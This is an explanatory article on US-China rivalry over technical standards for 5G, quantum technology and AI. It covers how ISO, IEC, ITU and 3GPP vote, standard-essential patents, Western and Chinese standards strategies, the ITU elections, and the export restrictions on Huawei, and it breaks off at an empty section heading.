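# US-China competition in AI, quantum technology and 5G: technical standards bodies and AI governance

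## Technical standards, the bodies that write them, and the technologies in dispute

The United States and China compete in artificial intelligence (AI), quantum technology and 5G, the fifth generation of mobile phone networks. They compete over research, sales, military uses and rules. The rules range from engineering specifications that let different makers' products work together to laws and agreements that governments hope will keep AI safe. Officials and researchers disagree about how much it matters which country writes the specifications, and about whether two competitors can agree to limit a technology in which each wants to lead. Much of the first disagreement is about who writes a specification, who votes on it, and what obliges anyone to follow it.

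### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is an agreed specification for how a product or process should work or connect to others. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) gives the shipping container as an example. Manufacturers everywhere build containers to the same dimensions, so ports can lift, stack and load them wherever they come from. But countries never agreed on one design for power sockets, so manufacturers make several versions of the same product and travellers carry adapters.

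A standards body is an organisation in which states, firms or experts agree on technical specifications. Governments founded the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in 1865 to make telegraph networks work across borders. It is now a United Nations agency, and its standards sector is called ITU-T. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) followed in 1906 and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 1947. In both, one national organisation represents each country. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes standards for mobile networks, with company engineers doing most of the work. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes internet protocols, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) writes many standards, including those behind Wi-Fi.

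*The geopolitics of digital standards* (Teleanu, 2021) separates formal standards, which a standards body adopts, from market standards, which prevail because a widely used product uses them. The QWERTY keyboard and the MP3 audio format are market standards. A market standard can later become a formal one, as Adobe's PDF format did when ISO adopted it.

### From proposal to product

Procedures vary from body to body, but the one that ISO and IEC use is a fair model of a formal process. The rulebook that ISO/IEC (2026) issued, the first single set of procedures for both organisations, takes a standard through these steps:

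1. A national organisation, or one of a few other entitled parties, proposes a standard and nominates a project leader, if possible with a first draft attached. The countries that participate in the relevant committee normally have twelve weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must promise experts for the work.
2. A working group of experts writes the draft. Countries appoint these experts, who then act in a personal capacity and not as national delegates.
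3. The draft goes to the whole committee for at least eight weeks of comment. Redrafting continues until the chair judges that there is consensus.
4. Every national organisation in ISO or IEC, including those outside the committee, may then vote on the text over twelve weeks. If the draft passes and needs no technical change, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise a revised text usually goes to a final six-week vote, after which nobody may alter its technical content.
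5. ISO or IEC publishes the standard, and national organisations may adopt it as their own.

A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the final vote after 36 months, though it can be extended once by up to a year. Sheehan and Feldgoise write that, across standards bodies, developing a standard usually takes eighteen months to three years or longer. They also observe that whoever writes the early drafts often has an outsized effect on the final text, which is one reason to look at the second step as closely as the fourth.

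"Consensus" here means that no important group of stakeholders maintains its opposition on a substantial issue, and that the committee has tried to reconcile conflicting arguments. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership alone decides whether consensus exists, though a dissatisfied party can appeal. This gives some influence to the secretariat, the national organisation that administers a committee. It circulates drafts, sets the agenda, proposes with the chair how to handle comments, and nominates the chair, who may serve for up to nine years. Analysts often count secretariats as a measure of national influence, and Western debate frequently cites the growing number held by China. The rules require both the secretariat and the chair to set aside any national position, and the chair has no vote. Holding a secretariat therefore gives a country some influence over procedure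 and timing, but well short of control over the result.

Teleanu points out that many published standards never reach the market. Sometimes a body also publishes several standards for the same purpose. ISO's committee on shipping containers, for example, could not agree on one option, so it published more than one and left the choice to buyers.

### Who holds the vote

A government that wants to sway a standard faces a different task in each body, because the vote belongs to different people.

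| Body | Who decides | What a text needs | Can one state stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-T, texts with policy or regulatory effects | Member states | Support from 70% of the states that reply, then no state delegation opposed | Yes |
| ITU-T, other texts | States and companies on equal terms | Four weeks of review without substantive comments, or further work and review | It can delay a text by commenting |
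| ISO and IEC | One national organisation per country | Two-thirds of participating countries' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | No |
| 3GPP | Member organisations, mostly companies | Consensus or, failing that, 71% of votes cast | States have no vote as states |
| IEEE | Individual engineers or, in some projects, companies | 75% of votes cast | States have no vote as states |
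| IETF | Anyone who takes part, as an individual | "Rough consensus", as the group's chairs judge it | There is no formal vote |

The ITU is the most governmental of these bodies. Its members include 194 states and more than a thousand companies, universities and other organisations (eTrade for all, *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability*, 2024). When a text has policy or regulatory effects, a delegation can approve it, abstain, record a reservation or ask for up to four more weeks to decide, but a single formal objection sends the text back (ITU, 2024). Campos (2022), in an ITU tutorial for committee leaders, presents "unopposed agreement" as an elegant way to avoid forcing a sovereign state to take a position before it is ready. A state can therefore block such a text on its own but cannot get one approved over another state's formal objection.

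Most ITU standards instead take a fast track. According to the ITU's *Standards approval* page, this track has been in use since 2001 and the average text on it is approved in about two months; until the mid-1990s, approval and publication took around four years. If experts consider a draft mature and nobody sends more than editorial corrections within four weeks, it becomes a standard. Substantive comments lead to revision and a further three-week review, and if that draws comments too, the text returns to a meeting. The weakness of this process is that a firm or government with nobody reading the drafts has, in practice, agreed to them.

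Under the double threshold in ISO and IEC, countries that never attended a committee meeting can decide whether a draft passes or fails. Suppose thirty countries participate in a committee and split 22 to 8 in favour of a draft. Its 73% support clears the first test, but it fails the second because more than a quarter of the votes are against it. If ten countries from outside the committee also vote in favour, the opposition falls to eight votes in forty and the draft passes. ISO and IEC discard negative votes submitted without technical comments, which makes purely political opposition a little harder to register.

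Each country has one vote in ISO. The American National Standards Institute, a private organisation, casts the vote for the United States, while the Standardization Administration of China, which is part of the state, casts China's.

A state has to work through companies in 3GPP. The partnership has seven regional and national partners: one each from China, the United States, Europe, South Korea and India, and two from Japan. Organisations join through a partner and can vote in the technical groups if they attend often enough to stay on the voting list. Large firms can enrol several subsidiaries, so the rules that 3GPP (2026) put into effect in January cap any corporate group at sixteen votes, and at eight through any one partner. Under the same rules, at most two elected leaders of a working group may come from companies with the same home partner, and after four years with two, only one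 may for the next four. The rules do not cap votes by country, so a country with many active telecoms firms has many votes. Nor do they address whether those firms vote together, which depends on the firms and their government.

The IETF and IEEE are formally the furthest from state control, because their participants speak for themselves or, at most, for an employer. But someone has to pay for engineers' time and travel, so a government that subsidises participation can affect who attends.

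### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, uses trade law's distinction between standards, which are voluntary, and technical regulations, which governments impose and which are mandatory. In practice, a standard can become a technical regulation, or acquire much the same force without becoming one.

Legislators can write a technical standard into law, and Teleanu describes three versions of this. In the European Union, a company can often show that it complies with a regulation by following a standard the regulation refers to. In the United States, standards can serve as a basis for regulation. In China, some standards are mandatory. Lawmakers like the arrangement because it spares them the technical detail, but it also lets whoever wrote the standard decide part of what the law requires.

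Public procurement can enforce a standard without a new law. If a ministry or a state-owned operator buys only equipment that meets a given standard, every supplier that wants the contract must meet it. Private and intergovernmental contracts can do the same. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that Chinese railway companies often require Chinese standards when they offer construction and finance together to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. If only Chinese firms make equipment to those standards, the buyer depends on them for maintenance for as long as the line runs. This is called lock-in, which means that changing supplier or standard has become too costly for the buyer.

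International standards can also gain legal force through the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreement on technical barriers to trade aims to stop governments from using product rules as disguised protection for local firms. Article 2.4, as set out in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, requires members to use relevant international standards "as a basis for their technical regulations" where such standards exist or are about to be completed. A government may depart from them if they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. This exception is broad, since those objectives include national security, health and the environment. The duty also applies only where a government regulates, so it does not oblige anyone to turn a standard into law.

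The WTO agreement doesn't list the bodies whose standards count as international, as the US Commerce Department's explainer *What are International Standards?* notes. A WTO committee has instead set six principles for how such a body should work: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. Governments generally treat ISO, IEC and ITU standards as qualifying, which is part of the reason states care about those three bodies. This approach also creates a loophole. Sheehan and Feldgoise warn that a country could pass its domestic standard through a weak international body and then require it at home as an "international" one, putting foreign firms at a disadvantage while appearing to comply with the treaty.

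### Patents inside standards

Standards often include patented techniques. A standard-essential patent is one that anyone who builds to the standard must use, and usually pay for. Without restrictions, its owner could charge almost anything or refuse to license a competitor, so standards bodies ask for a commitment in advance. Under the ISO/IEC rules, participants must disclose relevant patents they know of, and the owner must declare itself willing to negotiate licences worldwide on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. Without that declaration, the committee may not include the technique unless the organisation's governing council authorises it. Owners and users, not the standards bodies, negotiate the price, sometimes in court.

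In a hypothetical market where manufacturers sell a billion phones a year and owe $10 per phone in royalties for one standard, patent owners would share $10 billion a year in proportion to their patents.

- Firm A owns 20% of the patents by value and makes 5% of the phones. It collects $2 on each of the 950 million phones that others make, or $1.9 billion. It pays $8 on each of its own 50 million, or $0.4 billion. It ends the year $1.5 billion ahead.
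- Firm B owns no patents and makes 20% of the phones. It pays $10 on 200 million phones, or $2 billion.

In general, a firm's net royalty income is the total royalty pool multiplied by the difference between its share of the patents and its share of the phones. Royalties therefore flow from countries whose firms make many devices but own few patents to countries in the reverse position. Actual payments differ from this formula because firms trade patents, dispute which ones are essential, and do not always pay. A firm whose technique enters the standard also has an advantage beyond royalties, since it already knows how to build the technique while competitors must spend money to adapt their products.

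### Why 5G, quantum technology and AI

Governments were manoeuvring over standards long before the current US-China rivalry. Teleanu recalls that European countries voted as a bloc on mobile communications at a radio conference in 1992. The competing countries and the technologies in dispute have changed since then.

5G matters for both commerce and security. Earlier generations of mobile technology had competing standards in different regions, but 5G has essentially one, so a patent in it can earn royalties almost everywhere. This is why episodes such as the contest over 5G's error-correcting codes attract attention. A handful of suppliers make the network equipment. China's Huawei is among the largest, and the United States has no comparable maker of base stations. Operators keep their equipment for years and rely on the supplier for software updates, which led US officials to argue that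 a Chinese supplier could give Beijing a way to spy on or disrupt a network. Huawei denies this. Washington restricted American sales to the company in 2019 and pressed allies to keep it out of their networks.

Quantum technology uses the behaviour of single particles for computing, communication and measurement. It is strategically important largely because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the public-key encryption that protects bank transfers and government messages. A spy agency can store intercepted traffic now in the hope of reading it later. One defence is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but is meant to resist attack by quantum ones. Another is quantum key distribution, which sends encryption keys in a form that an eavesdropper disturbs by reading. With either defence, both ends of a connection must use the same method, so choosing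 a standard also means choosing whose cryptography to trust. Much of the hardware is still immature, so committees are settling terms and methods before a large market exists that could favour different ones.

AI has the widest range of uses of the three, from office work and scientific research to surveillance and weapons, and both governments regard leadership in it as a source of economic and military power. Teleanu notes that a technical specification for facial recognition can bear on privacy and discrimination as well as on whether two cameras exchange data. ISO and IEC have a joint subcommittee for AI, SC 42, and ITU (2025) lists a resolution on AI standardisation among the results of its assembly in New Delhi in October 2024. The rivalry over AI also extends beyond the standards bodies. Some researchers and officials fear that advanced systems could cause catastrophic harm whichever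 country builds them, and that both sides are tempted to cut precautions as they compete to build them first. A technical committee can specify how to test a system, but the two governments must decide whether to hold back one that fails.

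## The case for Western leadership in standards bodies

The US government and the European Commission, the EU's executive, think their own side should lead the bodies that write technical standards. They worry that China has learned to use these bodies for national advantage while Western governments left the work to private companies. The fullest official statement of this view is the White House's *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023), in which the Biden administration accused "strategic competitors", and China in particular, of tilting "what should be a neutral playing field".

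### The argument in four steps

Officials seldom lay out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from their strategies and from the think tanks that support them, it runs as follows:

1. Countries that hold committee posts and submit proposals get standards closer to what they want than they would otherwise get.
2. The resulting text favours some firms, or some values, over others.
3. Other countries adopt the technology that the text describes, at least partly because it is the standard.
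4. Adoption brings the favoured country revenue, makes other countries depend on it, and gives it political influence.

The claim that posts and proposals bring influence rests on procedure, since early drafts tend to survive and a secretariat sets the agenda. The White House adds that new standards often start from a proposal whose specifications relate to a company's own products. But the claim also assumes that standards would have been different if others had held the posts or made the proposals. China could double its secretariats without changing any standard if its officials ran committees much as Germans or Americans would have. Supporting the argument requires examples of text that is different because of who held the posts or made the proposals.

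A standard's text can show commercial or political favouritism. The White House gives two commercial examples. A proposal from Qualcomm, an American chip designer, became the basis for all 3G standards, and one from the Japanese operator NTT Docomo later became LTE, the main 4G standard. Firms can reinvest the licence fees they earn in research. The charge against China is that it promotes "prescriptive standards, irrespective of technical merit", often through proxy companies, to entrench its position in a market. A prescriptive standard specifies how to build a product instead of what it must achieve, so a competitor's different design can fail to comply even if it works just as well.

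The political worry is largely about surveillance. In *An EU Strategy on Standardisation* (2022), the European Commission complained that "other world regions" were leading international committees on facial recognition, lithium batteries and digital twins (virtual models of physical objects), and that the solutions they promoted were often incompatible with European values and rules. But commercial and political bias don't have to go together, since a battery standard could cost European firms a great deal without affecting anyone's rights.

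The boldest claim about adoption comes from the Council on Competitiveness, an American group of business, university and labour leaders, whose *Win the Global Technology Competition* says that "as standards are set, markets follow". Markets can also come first, since a dominant firm may see its design become the standard, and a seat on the committee then explains little of the firm's success. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, offers a more specific mechanism. Developing countries that cannot write their own standards adopt Chinese ones through bilateral agreements, and are then more likely to support those standards in international bodies. Adoption abroad would therefore help China win votes for later proposals.

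Of the three claimed benefits, revenue is the easiest to measure, because royalties and equipment sales leave records. Dependence means lock-in, where customers find it hard to switch suppliers. Influence is the vaguest, since it could mean threatening to withhold software updates or earning goodwill by building a network, which are very different. The White House wrote that China wanted to "reinforce coercive leverage", but did not say what Beijing would do with it.

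A standard does the harm these officials fear only if it passes all four steps, and most standards probably don't, given how many never reach the market. But a single standard on the scale of 3G would justify years of attendance at committees that produced nothing of value, and nobody knows in advance which committee will produce it. This is a reasonable case for attending many committees. For the same reason, even a long list of harmless Chinese proposals cannot refute the argument.

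The official case for Western leadership is in tension with the White House's own statement that well-functioning standards bodies choose ideas on technical merit, regardless of the proposer's nationality or employer. If standards bodies work this way, it should matter little who holds the posts, and if they don't, Western leaders would presumably tilt the text too. The best reply is that a committee can only judge the proposals in front of it, so it needs competent engineers from many countries to judge well. The strategy calls for both Western attendance and Western leadership, but this reply supports attendance more strongly.

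### China's state-guided system

According to a common saying in Chinese standards policy, third-tier companies make products, second-tier companies make technology and first-tier companies make standards. Clingendael dates the official promotion of this idea to the Communist Party's 2012 congress. China's Standardization Administration sets strategy and approves projects, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology represents the country at the ITU. Research institutes attached to the ministries develop many of the specifications. One of them, the China Electronics Standardisation Institute, works on AI.

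"China Standards 2035" was a research project, launched in 2018, though Western commentary often treats it as a master plan. It prepared the ground for the National Standardisation Development Outline, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in October 2021. One of the Outline's targets is for 85% of Chinese standards to match international ones. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), published by the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, finds this target ambiguous because China could reach it either by getting its own standards accepted abroad or by adopting international standards at home. Of these, only the acceptance of Chinese standards abroad would worry US policymakers.

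The outline also gives companies a larger role. Together with a 2018 change to the standardisation law, it gave legal status to standards written by industry associations. Private-sector experts now reportedly do much of the drafting in the national committees too. According to Clingendael, the government needed industry's expertise to improve the quality of Chinese standards but did not retreat, keeping control of mandatory national standards in areas such as security, AI and quantum technology.

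China's central and regional authorities back the policy with money, reportedly paying companies each year for leading the development of standards. The USSC describes subsidies or tax credits that depend on how many experts a company sends or how many proposals it submits. Such payments reward volume, and practitioners said there were so many submissions that they slowed committees down. The number of submissions shows effort but not necessarily influence. Huawei and other Chinese companies also took a more ordinary route, at first hiring experienced Westerners to represent them.

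The most serious charge is that Chinese delegates working on 5G were reportedly told to vote for Huawei's proposal, whichever company employed them. In 3GPP, such an order would turn many nominally independent company votes into one national vote, and the cap on each corporate group would not prevent it. Clingendael reports a related practice in the formal bodies, where European and other practitioners said that delegations align their votes although the rules forbid it, and that China can sometimes persuade other countries to join its side.

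These reports are testimony that outsiders cannot check, because the voting patterns are not public. If they are accurate, they show that China tried to control the outcome. The instruction's effect on the text depends on how the other delegates voted and how good the rival proposals were. The White House's strategy also calls for coordination, including a plan to "harness the support of like-minded allies and partners", but it has to rely on persuasion because it cannot tell a company like Qualcomm how to vote.

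### Counting seats and proposals

Much of the alarm about China's influence in standards bodies comes from counts of each country's committee memberships and leadership posts. China now participates in more ISO committees than any major Western country, but it does not hold the most secretariats in either ISO or IEC.

| Measure | China | United States | Germany | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO committees in which the country participates, March 2025 | 778 | 562 | 721 | Clingendael |
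| ISO committee secretariats, March 2025 | 90 | 92 | 134 | Clingendael |
| IEC committee secretariats, 2024 | 15 | 27 | 38 | USSC |

China's leadership posts at ISO rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, the third-largest national share. The USSC compiled this count from two decades of annual reports and archived web pages, and included convenors, who lead working groups, as well as secretariats. China's IEC secretariats rose from six in 2012 to fifteen in 2024, which still put it only sixth. American posts at ISO fell by 10% between 2016 and 2021, according to the White House.

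The usual measure at the ITU is contributions, the documents that members submit to committees. According to one dataset that the USSC cites, Chinese companies supplied 4% of annual contributions to telecommunications standards in 2002 and 55% by 2021. In 2019, according to Clingendael, they submitted 830 technical specifications on wired communications, more than Japan, the United States and South Korea combined. These figures are the best numerical evidence for Chinese predominance in any of the major bodies, but the ITU does not lead the technical work on mobile networks.

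Despite China's gains, Western countries remain in the majority. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes Japan and South Korea, still held 84% of ISO leadership posts in 2023. Non-OECD countries other than China held 4.5%, which leaves China with 11% to 12%. The OECD's share of IEC secretariats has stayed above 90% for the past decade.

None of these figures measures influence directly. A country counts the same whether it sends one delegate to a committee or five, and a secretariat for an obscure component counts the same as one for AI. Clingendael concedes that judging how strategic China's posts are would require examining the particular committees. Contribution counts include proposals that were not adopted. National totals also don't show who employs the experts. The USSC points out that an American multinational with offices in London, Frankfurt, Singapore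 and Sydney could pay for experts on several national delegations.

China's economy and research output have grown greatly since 1998, so some increase in its leadership posts was to be expected under any policy. The USSC compared leadership posts with patents and scientific papers and found that China held fewer posts than its output would predict, while Germany held more. The USSC acknowledges that Chinese subsidies may inflate the patent figures. It concluded that nobody had yet captured ISO or IEC but that the risk could emerge later.

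### What Washington and Brussels have done

The 2023 American strategy has four objectives (investment, participation, workforce, and "integrity and inclusivity") and eight lines of effort. Most of these are meant to make it easier for private organisations to participate. The White House promised more research funding, recognition of standards work as a proper use of federal research grants, training, and shorter visa waits for people attending priority meetings in the United States. It also pointed to a 2022 change in export-control rules that lets companies release certain technology while working on standards. The government would participate more directly where it is the official representative, as at the ITU, and in fields such as quantum technology, where American industry is young but standards work has already begun.

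The strategy gives plausible reasons why companies stay away from standards bodies. The technology may not be ready, they may fear exposing trade secrets, or they may have more immediate priorities than a committee that takes years to finish. Staying away can make sense for a company even when it harms the country, which is the economic case for a government subsidy. The same argument is also a fair defence of the Chinese subsidies, though a government can pay for attendance without paying for each proposal.

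In July 2024 the administration released a roadmap for carrying out the plan, the White House's *U.S. Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called concerns about Chinese conduct at the ITU legitimate. But its *Unpacking the Biden Administration’s Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023) argued that the strategy rested on a flawed understanding of standards and of the challenge from both China and the EU.

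The EU had acted first and given officials a larger role. In 2022 the European Commission created a High-Level Forum to set priorities, a hub to pool expertise and monitor international work, and the post of Chief Standardisation Officer. It said Europe was weak internationally partly because member states and companies did not coordinate or share resources. It also criticised Europe's own standards bodies, especially the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, where some multinationals had acquired more votes than the bodies representing all interested parties. The Commission therefore proposed that only delegates of European national standards bodies should decide on the standards it requests. This would reduce the power of American multinationals as well as Chinese ones. A broader revision of the EU's standardisation law is under way, and according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for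 the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, the Commission intended to present its proposal at the end of the third quarter of 2026.

The Trump administration has used blunter language. *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) is mostly about building and exporting American AI, but it includes a passage on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. It lists three complaints about AI proposals from the UN, the ITU and similar organisations: burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct that promote a cultural agenda, and the influence of Chinese companies on standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Only the last complaint is about China. The plan directs the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in these bodies to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence".

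The White House published its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) later that year. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025) highlighted the administration's wish that "U.S. technology and U.S. standards" should "drive the world forward", particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The 2023 strategy had referred to fair international standards that benefit everyone. Promoting "U.S. standards" is a more openly national aim, and Chinese officials could easily quote the phrase back to the United States.

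Practice has changed less than the wording. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, still describes the American approach as industry-led, market-driven and voluntary. *Bolstering American Leadership in Standards* (Evans and Leaman, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, lists a standards centre of excellence, an idea from the 2023 strategy, and a programme that began with 2023 funding and supports NIST staff who work on international standards. New work has focused on AI. In February 2026, NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that plan and take actions on a user's behalf. *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours American leadership, presents the initiative as a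 response to China.

Evans and Leaman also listed Chinese investment and influence among the main challenges to the existing system, along with EU regulation, which they feared would produce European standards that put American companies at a disadvantage. So the two governments that call for Western leadership agree more about China than about whose standards should prevail.

### The ITU elections

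Washington has sought leadership posts as well as participation. The State Department's plan for 2022 to 2026, quoted in *New Department of State Strategic Plan Calls for Radical Change*, called for a "concerted effort to elect leaders and place experts" in international organisations, particularly technical ones. The ITU was an obvious target, since Zhao Houlin, a Chinese official, had been its secretary-general since 2015. Clingendael treats his appointment as a prime example of China's success.

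Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who had run the ITU's development bureau, defeated a Russian candidate to become ITU secretary-general in September 2022, winning 139 of 172 votes, according to the ITU. Secretary of State Marco Rubio endorsed her for a second term in June 2025. Farge (2025), in *Trump administration backs U.S. candidate to retain UN telecoms post*, described this as a rare show of support for a multilateral body from an administration otherwise retreating from the UN. On 12 November 2026, at the ITU's four-yearly conference in Doha, Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed and received 164 of 173 votes, according to the ITU announcement carried by Business News This Week (2026).

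The United States got the result it wanted, but no Chinese candidate stood in either election, so the votes are weak evidence of whether states prefer American to Chinese leadership. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also hurt Russian candidates, and Russia again won no leadership post in 2026.

The other senior posts went to candidates from Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, wrote that the results left democratic nations in control, which is broadly true, although the post of deputy secretary-general went to the candidate from Bahrain, a monarchy. Alexander, a former US official, also thought that the open battles over internet governance were fading. China and the United States both won seats on the Council, which governs the ITU between conferences, and on the Radio Regulations Board. The board's twelve members interpret treaty rules and consider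 disputes over radio frequencies and satellites, so their decisions may well matter more to a satellite operator than anything the secretary-general does. China's member, Cheng Jianjun, is due to chair the board in 2027, according to *中国成功连任国际电信联盟理事国* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

The ITU secretary-general runs the organisation, manages its money and can draw attention to a cause. In her first term, Bogdan-Martin tightened spending, introduced AI into translation work and oversaw a coalition whose pledges for internet connections passed $120 billion. But the conference of member states sets the mandate, and the standards sector has its own elected director, Seizo Onoe of Japan. The secretary-general has no vote on standards and no authority over ISO, IEC or 3GPP. An American in the post cannot keep Chinese proposals out either. In September 2024, while Bogdan-Martin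 was in office, the ITU approved three Chinese proposals on 6G as candidate frameworks for further study.

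## The case that the threat to standards bodies is overstated

Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, share some of American officials' worries. They distrust the Chinese Communist Party, and they agree that a company gains royalties and a head start when its patented technology becomes the global standard. But they reject the belief that China is taking over standards bodies and successfully manipulating what those bodies publish. They think this belief comes from misunderstanding how the bodies reach decisions and how little a published standard can force anyone to do.

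### Two hurdles for a bad standard

A government that wants a standard to unfairly favour its own companies must first get the text through a committee and then get other companies to build products to it.

The need for consensus is the first obstacle to manipulating a standards body. Engineers from competing companies have the expertise to spot a slanted proposal and a commercial reason to oppose it, and each new participant reduces the weight of everyone else's vote. Sheehan and Feldgoise think older bodies such as ISO are especially hard to manipulate because they have sacrificed less due process for speed. They acknowledge reports of Chinese participants voting as a bloc but consider such cases exceptions, found mostly in bodies whose members are governments.

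They put more weight on the second hurdle, which is that most international standards are voluntary. If a faction forces through a bad text, the rest of the industry can usually ignore it. Companies already ignore many ITU-T standards and take no part in writing them. A government could therefore spend years winning a committee vote and gain nothing.

Companies' freedom to ignore a bad standard gives more protection in some technologies than in others. A phone that departs from the 5G standard cannot connect to a 5G network, and Sheehan and Feldgoise accept that the industry would find it difficult to abandon an agreed 5G standard, so nearly all the protection in 5G has to come from the committee stage. This freedom also protects better against useless standards than against slightly biased ones. Companies will ignore a specification that doesn't work, but they will probably adopt a good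 one that adds a few cents in royalties to each device.

### What American companies told NIST

In 2021 Congress ordered a study of Chinese influence on standards for emerging technologies, and NIST asked the public for comments. *How U.S. Businesses View China's Growing Influence in Tech Standards* (Feldgoise and Sheehan, 2021) examines the submissions from fifteen US private-sector organisations, most of them industry associations. Three asserted that Chinese participants were unfairly influencing procedures, and only one of them described a specific incident. The Telecommunications Industry Association did not think misconduct was widespread, but advised the government to watch ITU-T closely.

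American standards professionals also told Sheehan and Feldgoise in private conversations that Chinese participants usually followed the rules. They said some submitted good proposals, while others submitted weak ones that committees quickly dismissed.

Fifteen submissions is a small sample, even if each association represents many companies, and an organisation that reports no misconduct may still have seen some. Sheehan and Feldgoise raise this objection themselves. Companies may have feared a backlash in China, or worried that complaints would provoke Washington into a harmful overreaction. Twelve of the fifteen organisations also asked the government for subsidies, which gave them a reason to play up the Chinese threat, while ten wanted looser export controls, which gave them a reason to play it down. Sheehan and Feldgoise call their conclusion tentative and recommend a wider survey,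 perhaps by asking standards professionals directly.

*A New “Great Game?”*, a study that Congress had ordered, came out in August 2022 and largely supported the view that the threat is overstated. It reported that the vast majority of industry experts and other participants thought ISO and IEC had strong enough rules to stop any one country from exerting outsized influence across the organisation. ITU-T was the notable exception. The study came from CIRA, the research centre of a US defence contractor's subsidiary, Exovera, and CIRA had no obvious reason to minimise a Chinese threat.

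The best evidence against complacency comes from the same study, which found that China had arguably gained influence by steering foundational documents, such as roadmaps, terminologies and reference architectures (general plans of how the parts of a system fit together). Later standards build on these documents. Steering them breaks no rule, so a survey about misconduct would miss it. Outsiders can't easily measure it at ISO either, because ISO does not publish the nationality of a standard's authors. CIRA therefore recommended careful monitoring of the ISO and IEC groups that work on emerging technologies, even though it thought anxiety about China's growing membership might be overblown.

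### What this position concedes

Sheehan and Feldgoise accept that subsidised proposals have flooded some committees. ITIF's *America’s National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn’t Imperil Its Leadership* (2023) describes Chinese participants at ITU-T copying material from the internet or splitting one proposal into several. Many don't defend their submissions in the meeting, because their aim was simply to submit them. Some American companies have left ITU-T and similar bodies as a result. Their departure can make the problem worse, because consensus offers less protection once the people most likely to object have stopped attending.

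Not all subsidised proposals are weak. ITIF's *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape and How It Impacts U.S. Strategy* (2021) cites a 2019 count in which Huawei submitted 19,473 5G contributions to 3GPP and had 30% approved, while its Swedish competitor Ericsson submitted 15,072 and had 34% approved. ITIF treats Huawei's lower approval rate as a reason not to equate volume with influence. But by these figures, Huawei had about 5,800 contributions approved and Ericsson about 5,100, so the committees accepted more from Huawei despite rejecting most of what it sent. These counts are poor evidence for either side, because a small edit counts as much as a major invention.

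ITU-T's weakness also helps China protect its home market. Sheehan and Feldgoise consider ITU-T weak enough for China to exploit the loophole in world trade rules by passing off a domestic standard as an "international" one. The second hurdle doesn't prevent this, because a foreign company that wants to sell in China has to meet the standard even if companies elsewhere ignore it.

### The Huawei restrictions as a test of exclusion

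US export restrictions on Huawei, a major Chinese participant in standards bodies, unintentionally reduced American participation in standards work. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List, which restricts the transfer of American technology to the organisations on it. Engineers in standards meetings routinely share unpublished technical information, and many American companies concluded that they could not safely do so with Huawei present. They stopped attending working groups where its representatives were active.

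The Commerce Department issued a temporary licence that month for some 5G standards work with Huawei, according to *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024), but the confusion continued. IEEE and 3GPP issued statements about complying with the American rules, then revoked or reversed them after members reacted badly. Briefly in 2019, 3GPP working group chairs had to open meetings with a statement about compliance with US export regulations.

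It took the Commerce Department five years to repair most of the damage:

- In June 2020 it allowed companies to release certain technology to Huawei and 114 affiliates without a licence if the purpose was to develop or revise a standard, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2020), a trade law firm, explained. Ten of the fifteen organisations that wrote to NIST the following year called the department's remedy insufficient. Other blacklisted companies also took part in standards work, and the organisations wanted an exemption that covered all of them.
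- In September 2022 it extended the authorisation to other organisations on the Entity List, but only for specified items and activities. The new rule covered some cryptography and replaced definitions that companies had found confusing, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Standards Export Control Rule Published*. The main test became whether participants intended the resulting standard to be published.
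- In July 2024 it went further and took certain technology and software out of the export rules altogether when companies release it for standards work, whichever listed organisation receives it, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards related activity exemptions* (2024). The department also broadened its definition of standards work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) states the aim of keeping export controls from impeding American "participation and leadership" in legitimate standards work. This amounts to an admission that the earlier rules had been a problem. Under those rules, Huawei stayed in standards bodies while American participants left.

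ITIF also claims that companies outside American jurisdiction filled the gap, that some standards bodies moved to Europe and elsewhere, and that several Chinese companies set up parallel projects at home, many of them closed to foreigners. It gives no figures for these effects and names no standard that turned out differently because Americans were absent. There is good evidence of the withdrawals, but their effect on the standards is as hard to demonstrate as the effect of Chinese leadership posts.

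The episode is also a test of only one policy, a broad rule that the United States imposed alone and explained badly. A narrower rule, or a joint decision by many countries, might have different results. The episode does show that companies facing legal penalties will avoid much more than the government meant to forbid.

### Who becomes a chair

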